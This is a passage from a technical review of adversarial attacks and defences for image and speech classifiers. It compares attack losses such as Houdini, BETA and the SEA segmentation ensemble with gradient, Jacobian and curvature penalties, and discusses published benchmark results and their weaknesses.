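| Segmentation, targeted, mIoU halved | 0.0074 | 0.0054 |
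| Segmentation, targeted, final | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini needed a smaller change in seven of the eight rows, but the reduction ranges from 2% to 48%. NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, made its reviews public. One reviewer thought the two losses performed similarly on the image tasks. The other found Houdini clearly better for speech but saw no large difference for images. The published version includes the comparison after 100 steps, which is more favourable to Houdini, but that comparison fixes the number of steps and not the size of the change.

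The speech results are stronger. The target was a network modelled on the DeepSpeech 2 system, with a word error rate of 12% and a character error rate of 1.5% on unchanged recordings. Cisse and colleagues attacked 2,620 recordings with an ℓ∞ limit on changes to the spectrogram, the picture of sound frequencies over time that the network takes as input:

| ε | Word error rate, CTC attack | Word error rate, Houdini | Character error rate, CTC attack | Character error rate, Houdini |
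|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% | 9.3% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% | 4% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

At ε = 0.05, the word error rate under Houdini is 2.3 times that under the CTC attack. About 100 listeners correctly told altered recordings from the originals 53.73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An attack with the probit loss on 20 noisy copies of the network raised the character error rate further, to 5.97%, but listeners recognised all of its recordings as altered. Some Houdini recordings computed on a different network also made Google Voice produce garbled transcripts. Attempts to make the speech network output a chosen sentence mostly failed unless that sentence sounded like the original.

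The formula suggests that word error rate itself contributed little to the gain. With "forty two" as a fixed rival transcript, the task loss and the exponential factor are each a single positive number that multiplies the whole gradient. A step under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so neither factor affects it. The step lowers the score of the true transcript and raises that of "forty two", whereas the CTC attack only lowers the score of the true transcript. The advantage may therefore come from having a rival. Running the attack again with the task loss set to 1 would test this.

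Cisse and colleagues did not train a defended network. They say in their introduction that adversarial examples help to improve robustness as well as to evaluate it, but their experiments only cover attacks. Parseval networks, which Cisse and others proposed in the same year, do change training, but they are a separate method. Wiyatno and colleagues list Houdini among attacks, not defences, and a limited search of preprints found no later work that trains with it.

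### Houdini as a training loss: an analysis

Without experiments, the formula is the best guide to how Houdini would behave in training, so the claims that follow are inferences from it.

In its basic form, Houdini is zero whenever the prediction is right, however narrow the lead, so it doesn't encourage the margin that robustness requires. The classifier in the earlier example, where cat leads dog by 1, would receive no correction on a picture of a cat, although an attacker can easily overturn that lead. Training would stop as soon as the network classified every clean image correctly, which ordinary networks nearly achieve anyway.

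Using the highest-scoring wrong output as the rival fixes this. For the cat, δg is then 1, the loss is 0.159 and the gradient has size 0.242, so training widens the lead. Houdini is no longer a lower bound on the network's actual task loss, because it is positive even for correct predictions. But twice its value is an upper bound, because the probability is at least one half whenever the prediction is wrong. An upper bound is more useful to a developer, because a small loss then implies few errors.

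The more serious problem is that the gradient shrinks towards zero when δg is large, whether positive or negative. This is harmless for images that the network already gets right by a wide margin. But if a wrong class leads by 4 points, the gradient has size 0.0001, compared with 0.98 for two-class cross-entropy. Such cases would be common when training on strongly perturbed images, so the images on which the attack had succeeded most would contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The same would happen early in training, when the network is often badly wrong.

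Houdini also depends on the scale of the scores, because γ always has a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change any predictions or adversarial examples, but it raises a lead of 0.5 to 5 and cuts the loss from 0.31 to less than a millionth. This scaling also lowers cross-entropy, though less steeply. Once the lead exceeds about 14 points, 32-bit arithmetic rounds Houdini's gradient to zero, and an attack that relies on that gradient stops changing the input. A network trained with Houdini could therefore look robust to Houdini attacks only because of gradient masking.

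A more promising use would be to choose the perturbed inputs with Houdini and update the weights with a conventional loss. For a classifier with one label per image, Houdini's input gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient of g(x, ŷ) − g(x, y), so both give the same sign step or normalised step when the rival ŷ is fixed. The attacker can therefore increase the score difference directly and avoid the fading gradient. The exponential factor in Houdini's gradient does matter in tasks with many outputs, where each joint or pixel has its own Houdini term, because it gives most weight to outputs that are close to changing.

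### Separate objectives for attacker and developer

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes a general argument for giving the attacker a different loss. Surrogate losses such as cross-entropy are, up to scaling, upper bounds on the classification error. Lowering an upper bound is a sensible way to lower the error, but the attacker in the min-max objective raises the bound, which does not guarantee that the error rises.

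Their example compares two perturbed versions of an image with K possible classes. With K = 10, the network could give the correct class a probability of 0.11 on the first version, one rival 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. On the second, it could give the correct class 0.49, one rival 0.51 and the rest zero. The cross-entropy losses are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first version, which the network still labels correctly, and misses the second, which is the adversarial example.

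How often this matters depends on the number of classes, K. If the correct class has a probability above one half, the prediction must be right, and if it is below 1/K, the prediction must be wrong. Cross-entropy can only mislead the attacker between these two points, where the loss is from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 with a thousand. With two classes, the range vanishes and the two kinds of attacker agree.

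Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the lead of a wrong class over the correct one:

max over j ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ f(x + δ)_j − f(x + δ)_y ]

where f(x)_j is the logit of class j. They prove that if this maximum is positive, the maximising δ produces an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists within the budget. The attacker has therefore swapped an error with no gradient for a differentiable objective without approximating anything. The developer still minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

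Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs gradient ascent separately for every wrong class, projects each perturbation back into the budget, and keeps the one that gives its wrong class the largest lead over the correct class. The guarantee holds for the true maximum, which gradient ascent may miss. The amount of computation also grows with the number of classes. The comparison in Robey's thesis uses 30 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10, or 270 steps per image.

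Robey and colleagues report that BETA matches AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Training on BETA examples gave adversarial accuracy comparable to that of standard adversarial training, without robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy falls on test images late in training while still rising on training images. They conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of using the wrong surrogate. One algorithm on one dataset is limited support for such a general claim, and correcting the attacker's objective evidently did not bring a large gain in adversarial accuracy. It also removes the justification that Danskin's theorem gives for holding the perturbation constant during the weight update, because the theorem assumes that attacker and defender share an objective.

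An upper bound ensures that a network with a very small loss makes few errors, but the network with the smallest loss may not be the one with the fewest errors. A loss is called consistent if minimising it also minimises errors. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) study this property for two-class problems. They prove that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting without assumptions about the data. Under certain conditions, a bounded loss that slopes down to zero over a fixed margin and is flat elsewhere is consistent for some simple models. Houdini with a rival has a similar, smoother shape. The theorems don't cover Houdini, but they suggest that its flat regions are more of a problem for finding good weights than for defining which weights are good.

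### Segmentation and the choice of attack loss

The choice of attack loss matters most in semantic segmentation, where a single perturbation has to change the labels of more than 100,000 pixels. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) explain why the usual attack, PGD on the summed cross-entropy of all pixels, does badly. The input gradient is a sum over all pixels, and under cross-entropy the pixels that are already misclassified contribute most to it. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the attack keeps increasing the loss on these pixels and makes little progress on those still classified correctly.

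Croce and colleagues propose losses that shift weight away from pixels the network already mislabels. Masked cross-entropy drops these pixels entirely. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. Unlike cross-entropy, it is bounded, and its gradient vanishes as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the correct class's score, calculated from the formulas for a pixel with two possible classes. The Houdini values are for a fixed rival and a task loss of 1.

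| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.118 | 0.367 |
| 0.4 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.367 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.00001 |

A badly misclassified pixel counts about ten times as much under cross-entropy as one classified correctly with probability 0.9, but the misclassified pixel counts for less under the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A drawback of masking is that a pixel dropped from the loss can return to its correct label, and the attack may then oscillate.

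A third loss targets mIoU. Researchers compute mIoU over a whole test set, so an attacker can't optimise it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues use the fact that a class's IoU is never higher than the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly. mIoU is therefore at most the average accuracy over classes, which splits into a sum over images. So the attack uses masked cross-entropy and divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training images, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

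The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs all three losses for 300 iterations each and keeps the worst result. Each run starts with twice the permitted budget and shrinks it in stages. The table gives pixel accuracy on the PASCAL-VOC photographs under SEA and under CosPGD and SegPGD, two earlier adaptations of PGD to segmentation.

| Defended model and budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
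| DDC-AT, 2/255 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| DDC-AT, 8/255 | 4.5% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PIR-AT, 8/255 | 77.8% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| PIR-AT, 12/255 | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% |

DDC-AT is an earlier form of adversarial training for segmentation whose models had seemed robust. SegPGD had already undermined that claim at 8/255, and SEA refuted it even at a quarter of that budget. PIR-AT, the method of Croce and colleagues, is 17 points less accurate under SEA than under SegPGD at 12/255. SEA uses three times as many iterations, but masked cross-entropy alone lowers accuracy to 31.5% with the same 300 iterations as SegPGD. Most of the difference therefore comes from the new loss and the shrinking budget.

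PIR-AT is adversarial training with five PGD steps on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, starting from an adversarially trained image classifier. The gap of 71.7% to 0.0% is partly due to a newer architecture, but PIR-AT still reaches 50.6% at 8/255 on the same architecture as DDC-AT. The starting point matters most when training is short. With two attack steps and 50 epochs, a network that started from an ordinary classifier had 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, while one that started from a robust classifier had 50.2%.

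Croce and colleagues also tried their attack losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this, because a gradient that vanishes on badly misclassified pixels helps an attacker but harms training. Houdini's gradient fades in the same way. This is the closest any published result comes to testing such a gradient in training, and it counts against using Houdini as a training loss.

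Pixel accuracy can itself be a poor task loss. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, retested these defences with ten attacks, not including Houdini. Every model whose training batches were half clean and half perturbed, including DDC-AT, fell to nearly zero on all measures. The PIR-AT models kept about 70% pixel accuracy, but 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL-VOC validation images are background, so a network that labelled everything as background would score slightly higher. The smaller PIR-AT model still labelled 53% of the other pixels correctly under attack. When Halmosi and colleagues left out the background and averaged IoU image by image, however, its score fell from 42.29% to 7.31%. In their examples, the attack largely spares a big bird but erases small ones, which barely affects pixel accuracy because small objects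 contain so few pixels.

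## Adding a penalty on the input gradient

Changing the attacker's loss has so far brought little improvement in training. A developer can also train without an attacker by adding a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training penalises the same quantity to first order. The idea is older than the discovery of adversarial examples, but for years it gave less robustness than adversarial training. In 2024, researchers nearly matched adversarial training on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, when they applied the penalty to a network with smooth activation functions.

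### Double backpropagation

The total loss is

L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖_q

As in the first-order formula, the norm has to match the threat model: ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ attacker and ℓ2 for an ℓ2 attacker. One training step has five operations:

1. Run a mini-batch of images forward through the network to obtain the loss L.
2. Run backward to the pixels to obtain the input gradient g, and keep a record of this calculation.
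3. Compute the chosen norm of g for each image.
4. Multiply it by λ and add it to L.
5. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and take a descent step.

The fifth operation differentiates g, which is already a derivative, because g depends on the weights. This is why the method is called double backpropagation. The software computes only the derivative of the norm with respect to the weights, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the network. It doesn't need the full table of second derivatives, which would have an entry for every pair of a pixel and a weight.

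Drucker and Le Cun introduced this method, called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s to help networks generalise, using a squared-error loss. Lyu, Huang and Liang proposed gradient penalties against adversarial examples in 2015. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested double backpropagation as a defence, using cross-entropy and the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient.

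Squaring the norm corresponds to a different attacker. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, replace the hard limit ε with a cost, so that a change v of any size is allowed but costs the attacker ‖v‖²/(2δ). If the loss is linear, the most the attacker can gain after paying is

max over v of [ g · v − ‖v‖₂²/(2δ) ] = (δ/2) · ‖g‖₂²

whereas the hard limit gives ε‖g‖₂. In training, the squared penalty acts most strongly on images with large gradients and fades as the gradient shrinks. The plain norm keeps the same pull all the way to zero.

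The penalty adds a moderate amount of computation to training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) count each forward or backward run as one pass in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. By this count, ordinary training takes two passes per mini-batch, double backpropagation takes five, and adversarial training with a three-step attack (PGD-3) takes eight.

### The finite-difference shortcut

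Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks and estimated the gradient's size from two values of the loss:

‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂² ≈ [ (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h ]², with d = g / ‖g‖₂

The first backward run finds the direction d, which the software then treats as a constant. The software moves the image a short distance h in that direction and computes the loss there with a second forward run. The penalty is then a function of the two losses, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it. For the linear classifier with weights 2 and −1 in the earlier worked example, the exact ℓ2 norm of the input gradient is 0.601, and the estimate with h = 0.01 is 0.606.

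Finlay and Oberman describe this as two regular runs of backpropagation. The second has to cover both x and x + h·d, so counted separately there are two forward and three backward passes, again five in total. The method is faster because it never has to differentiate a derivative. They measured a speed gain of roughly 10% on MNIST networks and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks.

For an ℓ∞ attacker, the direction becomes sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of values in the image. An FGSM step has the same direction but is much longer. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, a step size of h = 0.01 changes each value by 0.00018, about 1/170 of the usual 8/255. The finite difference estimates the slope next to the image and extrapolates from it, whereas single-step adversarial training computes the loss at the edge of the budget.

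The estimate in the example is slightly too high because the loss curves upward. Finlay and Oberman consider this error useful, since lowering the estimate also discourages upward curvature. This effect must be weak on its own over so short a distance.

### Which gradient to penalise

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇ₓL = Σ_k (p_k − t_k) · ∇ₓz_k

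where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. There are therefore two ways to make it small. The network can become less sensitive to its input, which shrinks the ∇ₓz_k, or it can become more confident on the training images, which shrinks the factors p_k − t_k. Only the first helps against an attacker. Multiplying both weights of the linear classifier by ten cuts the ℓ1 norm of its loss gradient from 0.807 to 0.0014 without removing a single adversarial example. Cross-entropy itself rewards higher confidence on correctly classified images, so neither term of the total loss prevents this.

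A penalty on the Jacobian avoids the problem. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose row k is ∇ₓz_k, so it records how every logit responds to every pixel. Gu and Rigazio had proposed an early penalty of this kind, and Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise the Frobenius norm of J. Their justification is a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance d* from an image to the nearest decision boundary:

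d* ≥ min over k ≠ y of (z_y − z_k) / (√2 · ‖J‖_F)

If the logits were linear, the distance to the boundary with class k would be the lead z_y − z_k divided by the length of its gradient, ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_k. This gradient is the difference between two rows of J, so its length is at most √2‖J‖_F, and the distance is at least (z_y − z_k)/(√2‖J‖_F). With a lead of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 2, the boundary is at least 0.35 away, as far as the linear approximation holds.

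Dividing all logits by ten would also reduce this penalty without moving the decision boundary. But here the cross-entropy term discourages such scaling. In the linear example, the scaling would raise cross-entropy from 0.313 to 0.644.

The Jacobian takes more computation than the loss gradient. Each backward pass yields one row, so computing the Jacobian exactly takes ten passes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, whereas the loss gradient always takes one. The related cross-Lipschitz penalty uses the difference between every pair of rows, giving 45 terms for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand.

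The loss gradient is therefore the practical choice when there are many classes, provided that something else in training limits the network's confidence. The Jacobian suits tasks with few classes, and it also suits images without labels because its formula doesn't contain y. Jakubovitz and Giryes apply it to networks that have already been trained normally, which it suits as well. Such a network is usually so confident on its training images that their loss gradients are close to zero, so a penalty on those gradients would have little effect.

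Yu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, offer a compromise that needs less computation. They penalise the gradient of the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Because this difference is a single number, its gradient takes one backward pass for any number of classes, and it doesn't vanish when the network is highly confident.

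### Early results

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers and images of letters. In black-box tests, with FGSM examples computed on other networks, their penalised networks kept much more accuracy than undefended ones. Adversarial training with FGSM at ε = 0.3 was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to that size, but the penalty was generally better for larger ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. They also chose λ by its accuracy on black-box FGSM examples, the easier test.

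Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their method outperformed adversarial training, the loss-gradient penalty and the cross-Lipschitz penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used two attacks, FGSM and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Neither attack is as demanding as PGD with many steps at a fixed budget.

Yu and colleagues attacked a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a ten-step variant of PGD. At ε = 3, apparently on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the network trained with a loss-gradient penalty classified 2.6% of images correctly, compared with 50.1% for the one trained with their own penalty. At ε = 9 the figures were 0.4% and 17%. The loss-gradient network classified 19.1% correctly under FGSM at ε = 3, so the single-step attack made it look much more robust than it was. The gap is consistent with the argument about confidence, although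 Yu and colleagues did not test whether confidence was the cause. They tested only one configuration of each penalty, and their comparison predates AutoAttack.

By 2019 reviewers had good reason to distrust defences that produce small gradients. Ross and Doshi-Velez had seen the problem in defensive distillation, an earlier method that trains a network on the output probabilities of another. On MNIST its gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM returned the original images unchanged. Finlay and Oberman therefore combined PGD with three attacks known to get around gradient masking, including one that uses no gradients at all. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the most successful attack on each:

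| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty clearly improves robustness, and it takes half the training time of adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points, but at 8/255 this holds only for the network trained on the smaller budget. The network trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points, though its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower. On ImageNet, their ResNet-50 with λ = 1 took 34 hours to train on four graphics cards, against 20 for ordinary training. Its top-5 accuracy was 47.2% at 2/255 but only 4.1% at 8/255. They trained it with an ℓ2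 penalty, which does not match the threat model used in these tests.

### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training does shrink the input gradient in practice. In publicly available copies of Swin-B, a vision transformer, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average ℓ1 norm of 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. They asked how much robustness would follow from reducing that norm directly, using only unaltered images, and trained on the loss

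0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation that converts pixel values to the scale the network receives, so ε/σ is the budget on that scale. Dividing the formula by 0.8 turns it into L plus 1.5 times the first-order effect of the attack. To first order, then, the network trains against a budget of 6/255, half as large again as the one in the test.

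Both defended networks started from the same kind of ordinarily trained Swin-B and continued for 100 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

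At a budget of 4/255, the penalty reaches 92% of adversarial training's accuracy with 63% of the computation. The accuracy gap narrows from 4.54 points at 4/255 to 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255, as the first-order account predicts. Adversarial training might do better at the smaller budgets if those budgets were also used in training. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stays below 10 points at every budget up to 32/255.

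Training for another 30 epochs with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%.

Several checks make gradient masking an unlikely explanation. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. Doubling the iterations of its other attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples computed on the adversarially trained network. PGD on the penalised network's own gradient brought accuracy down further, to 54%, as expected when the gradient is informative.

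The penalty also avoided the catastrophic overfitting that occurred when the same architecture was trained on FGSM examples. At epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalty probably avoided this because it involves no perturbed images, so the network has no telltale pattern to learn.

A smaller test on CIFAR-10 had a similar outcome. At 8/255, the penalised network reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, while the adversarially trained network reached 42.05% and 69.81%. Both AutoAttack accuracies are well below the 53.44% average of the leaderboard models that Bunzel collected, so both networks are fairly weak. The ImageNet result is more persuasive, but it comes from a single group.

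### Why smooth activations matter

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. For years, the usual choice was ReLU, which outputs u if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. GELU multiplies u by the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and SiLU multiplies it by 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

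Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs, retrained it for three epochs to recover its accuracy, and then applied each defence for 50 epochs. The version that kept ReLU went through the same steps. Attacked accuracy is under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | PGD-3 training, clean | PGD-3 training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
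| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU adds 23 points of adversarial accuracy to the gradient penalty and one point to adversarial training.

A single unit shows why double backpropagation has trouble with ReLU. Suppose the unit contributes a · φ(wx + b) to the loss, where φ is the activation function. Its contribution to the input gradient is a · w · φ′(wx + b), and training needs to know how that changes with the weights. With respect to b, the rate of change is

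a · w · φ″(wx + b)

For ReLU, the second derivative φ″ is zero everywhere except at u = 0, where it doesn't exist. The update therefore doesn't account for the unit switching on or off, even if a tiny shift in b would add the full a · w to the gradient. For GELU, φ″ is about 0.80 at u = 0, and for SiLU it is 0.5, so the update does account for the change. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out more generally that the gradient of a ReLU network isn't differentiable, so nothing guarantees that a descent step will lower the penalty.

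ReLU can also undermine the penalty after training, because the slope can jump just beyond the image. With a smooth activation, if the slope is small at the image, it is also fairly small nearby, as long as the curvature is moderate.

ReLU networks don't always fail, however. Finlay and Oberman's reached 41.3% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their finite difference evaluates the loss at a second point, where some units may have switched, so its update may capture part of what double backpropagation misses. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that even smooth networks collapsed under a strong penalty unless training used an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, which may explain some of the earlier poor results.

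### Penalising the direction of the gradient

When plotted as pictures, the input gradients of robust networks follow the outlines of objects, while those of ordinary networks resemble noise. In the Swin-B networks, the correlation between the logarithm of the loss gradient's size at a pixel and the logarithm of the image's edge strength there was −0.44 after ordinary training and +0.57 after either defence.

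Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether this pattern contributes to robustness or merely accompanies it by training a network to align its gradients with edges, without penalising the gradients' size. The extra term rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of one logit and a map of the image's edges. The training code picks the logit at random, favouring classes to which the network assigns high probability. The network had a clean accuracy of 76.80% and a robust accuracy of 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

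They conclude that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, but their failed attempts weaken this claim. In 27 epochs, they could not align the loss gradient with edges at all. They did align the absolute size of the logit gradient with edges, but that network wasn't robust because its gradient flipped sign from pixel to pixel. An edge-like pattern of sensitivity is evidently not enough for robustness, and the smoothness that came with the robust version may have mattered more.

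In *DeepDefense*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) align the loss gradient g with the image x and, in the first few layers, with each layer's features. They reason that if g is parallel to x, a change at right angles to x has no first-order effect on the loss. But an attacker can also change the image in other directions, and alignment doesn't reduce ε‖g‖₂, the first-order gain from the best ℓ2 step of size ε. Lin and colleagues argue that changes parallel to the image mostly rescale its existing features and seldom mislead a network.

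Their own tests on CIFAR-10 cast doubt on the defence. The table compares it with PGD adversarial training at one common but unstated budget. The first three attacks in the table use gradients, and Square is AutoAttack's gradient-free attack:

| Attack | Undefended | PGD training | DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| APGD, targeted | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
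| Square | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and its targeted variant tries to make the network predict particular wrong classes. Accuracy falls from 74.57% to 19.35% as the attack improves, and the method goes from well ahead of adversarial training to behind it. This is typical of gradient masking. Lin and colleagues also report 86.54% under AutoAttack, but they report 86.34% for the undefended network on the same test. AutoAttack includes targeted APGD, which made the undefended network misclassify every image, so the AutoAttack figures can't be right. The targeted APGD result is the reliable one, and it gives no reason to prefer the method to adversarial training.

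### A penalty that needs no input gradient

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, obtain similar information without differentiating with respect to the input. A ReLU changes a layer's values z_ℓ into σ(z_ℓ), and the difference σ(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ is the correction that this layer's ReLUs make. Their method passes each correction through the remaining layers with the ReLUs left out. This yields one vector of logit changes per layer, φ_ℓ. (The name of the method comes from writing each correction as half of a Householder reflection, which mirrors a vector in a plane.) The penalty is

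R = Σ_ℓ CE( f(x) + γ · φ_ℓ , softmax f(x) )

where CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the vector of logits and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. It is large when a shift along one of these vectors would change the network's own prediction.

The method assumes that these corrections identify the directions in which the network is most sensitive. Johnson and Rim tested this on an undefended MNIST network by taking successful adversarial perturbations and removing their components along seven corresponding input directions. The share of images that the attack changed fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

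Training with the penalty took 12.7 seconds per epoch, slightly less than the 13.4 they estimate for PGD-3 training. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, which makes the results more trustworthy than those for DeepDefense. Budgets in the table are shares of the image's own ℓ2 length, except in the last row:

| Budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | PGD-3 training | PGD-40 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
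| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| 0.1 in ℓ∞ | 25.00% | 70.05% | 86.47% | 88.67% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their penalty matches adversarial training up to a budget of 0.02. The undefended network also has 98.63% accuracy at that budget, so there is little to defend against. In the third row, which is more informative, the penalty more than triples the undefended accuracy but remains 12 points behind PGD-3 training, which takes almost the same amount of computation. All the experiments are on MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the approximation would hold for more detailed images.

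### What the gradient at one point leaves out

A small gradient at an image does not by itself limit the loss further away. Suppose the loss along some direction is max(0, 100 · (t − 0.01)), where t is the distance from the image. At t = 0 the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the penalty is also zero. At t = 8/255 the loss is 2.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12 for the correct class.

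Finlay and Oberman make this precise. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the budget, and let ℓ₀ be a value below which the prediction is certain to be correct. No adversarial example exists within ε if

ℓ₀ − L(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖_q

A gradient penalty reduces only the right-hand side. If ω(ε) is larger than ℓ₀ − L(x), the condition fails even if the gradient is zero. For all but the simplest networks, ω can only be estimated, so the inequality is more useful for understanding what robustness requires than for certifying it.

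Measurements show the same limit. On MNIST, Jakubovitz and Giryes compared the average Jacobian norm at clean images with that at images altered by DeepFool. The norm rose by 75% with their penalty, from 0.0315 to 0.055, but only from 0.141 to 0.143 after adversarial training. The norm depends on the scale of the logits, so its level is hard to compare across networks, but the increase within each network is informative.

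The two defended Swin-B networks have the same average ℓ2 gradient norm at clean images, 0.31, although one is 4.54 points more robust than the other. Along the path of a five-step PGD attack, the penalised network starts with the lower loss, but its gradient and curvature then grow faster, and its loss exceeds the adversarially trained network's before the path ends.

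## Adding a penalty on curvature

Curvature penalties limit the upward bend in the loss, which a gradient penalty does not measure. They have had mixed results as replacements for adversarial training, but they address the main failure of single-step training, in which a network learns to resist only the attack it trains on.

### What the second-order term adds

The next term in the expansion of the loss contains the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values:

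L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

For the linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1), H is p(1 − p) · wwᵀ, where p = 0.731 is the probability of the correct label. The worst ℓ∞ change at ε = 0.1 shifts the score by −0.3, so the curvature term is ½ × 0.197 × 0.3² = 0.009. It raises the estimate of the worst-case loss from 0.394 to 0.403, which matches the true value to three decimals. At ε = 0.5 it raises the estimate from 0.717 to 0.938, while the true value is 0.974.

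Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, work out what curvature does to robustness when the loss is exactly quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the label, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward most. The ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

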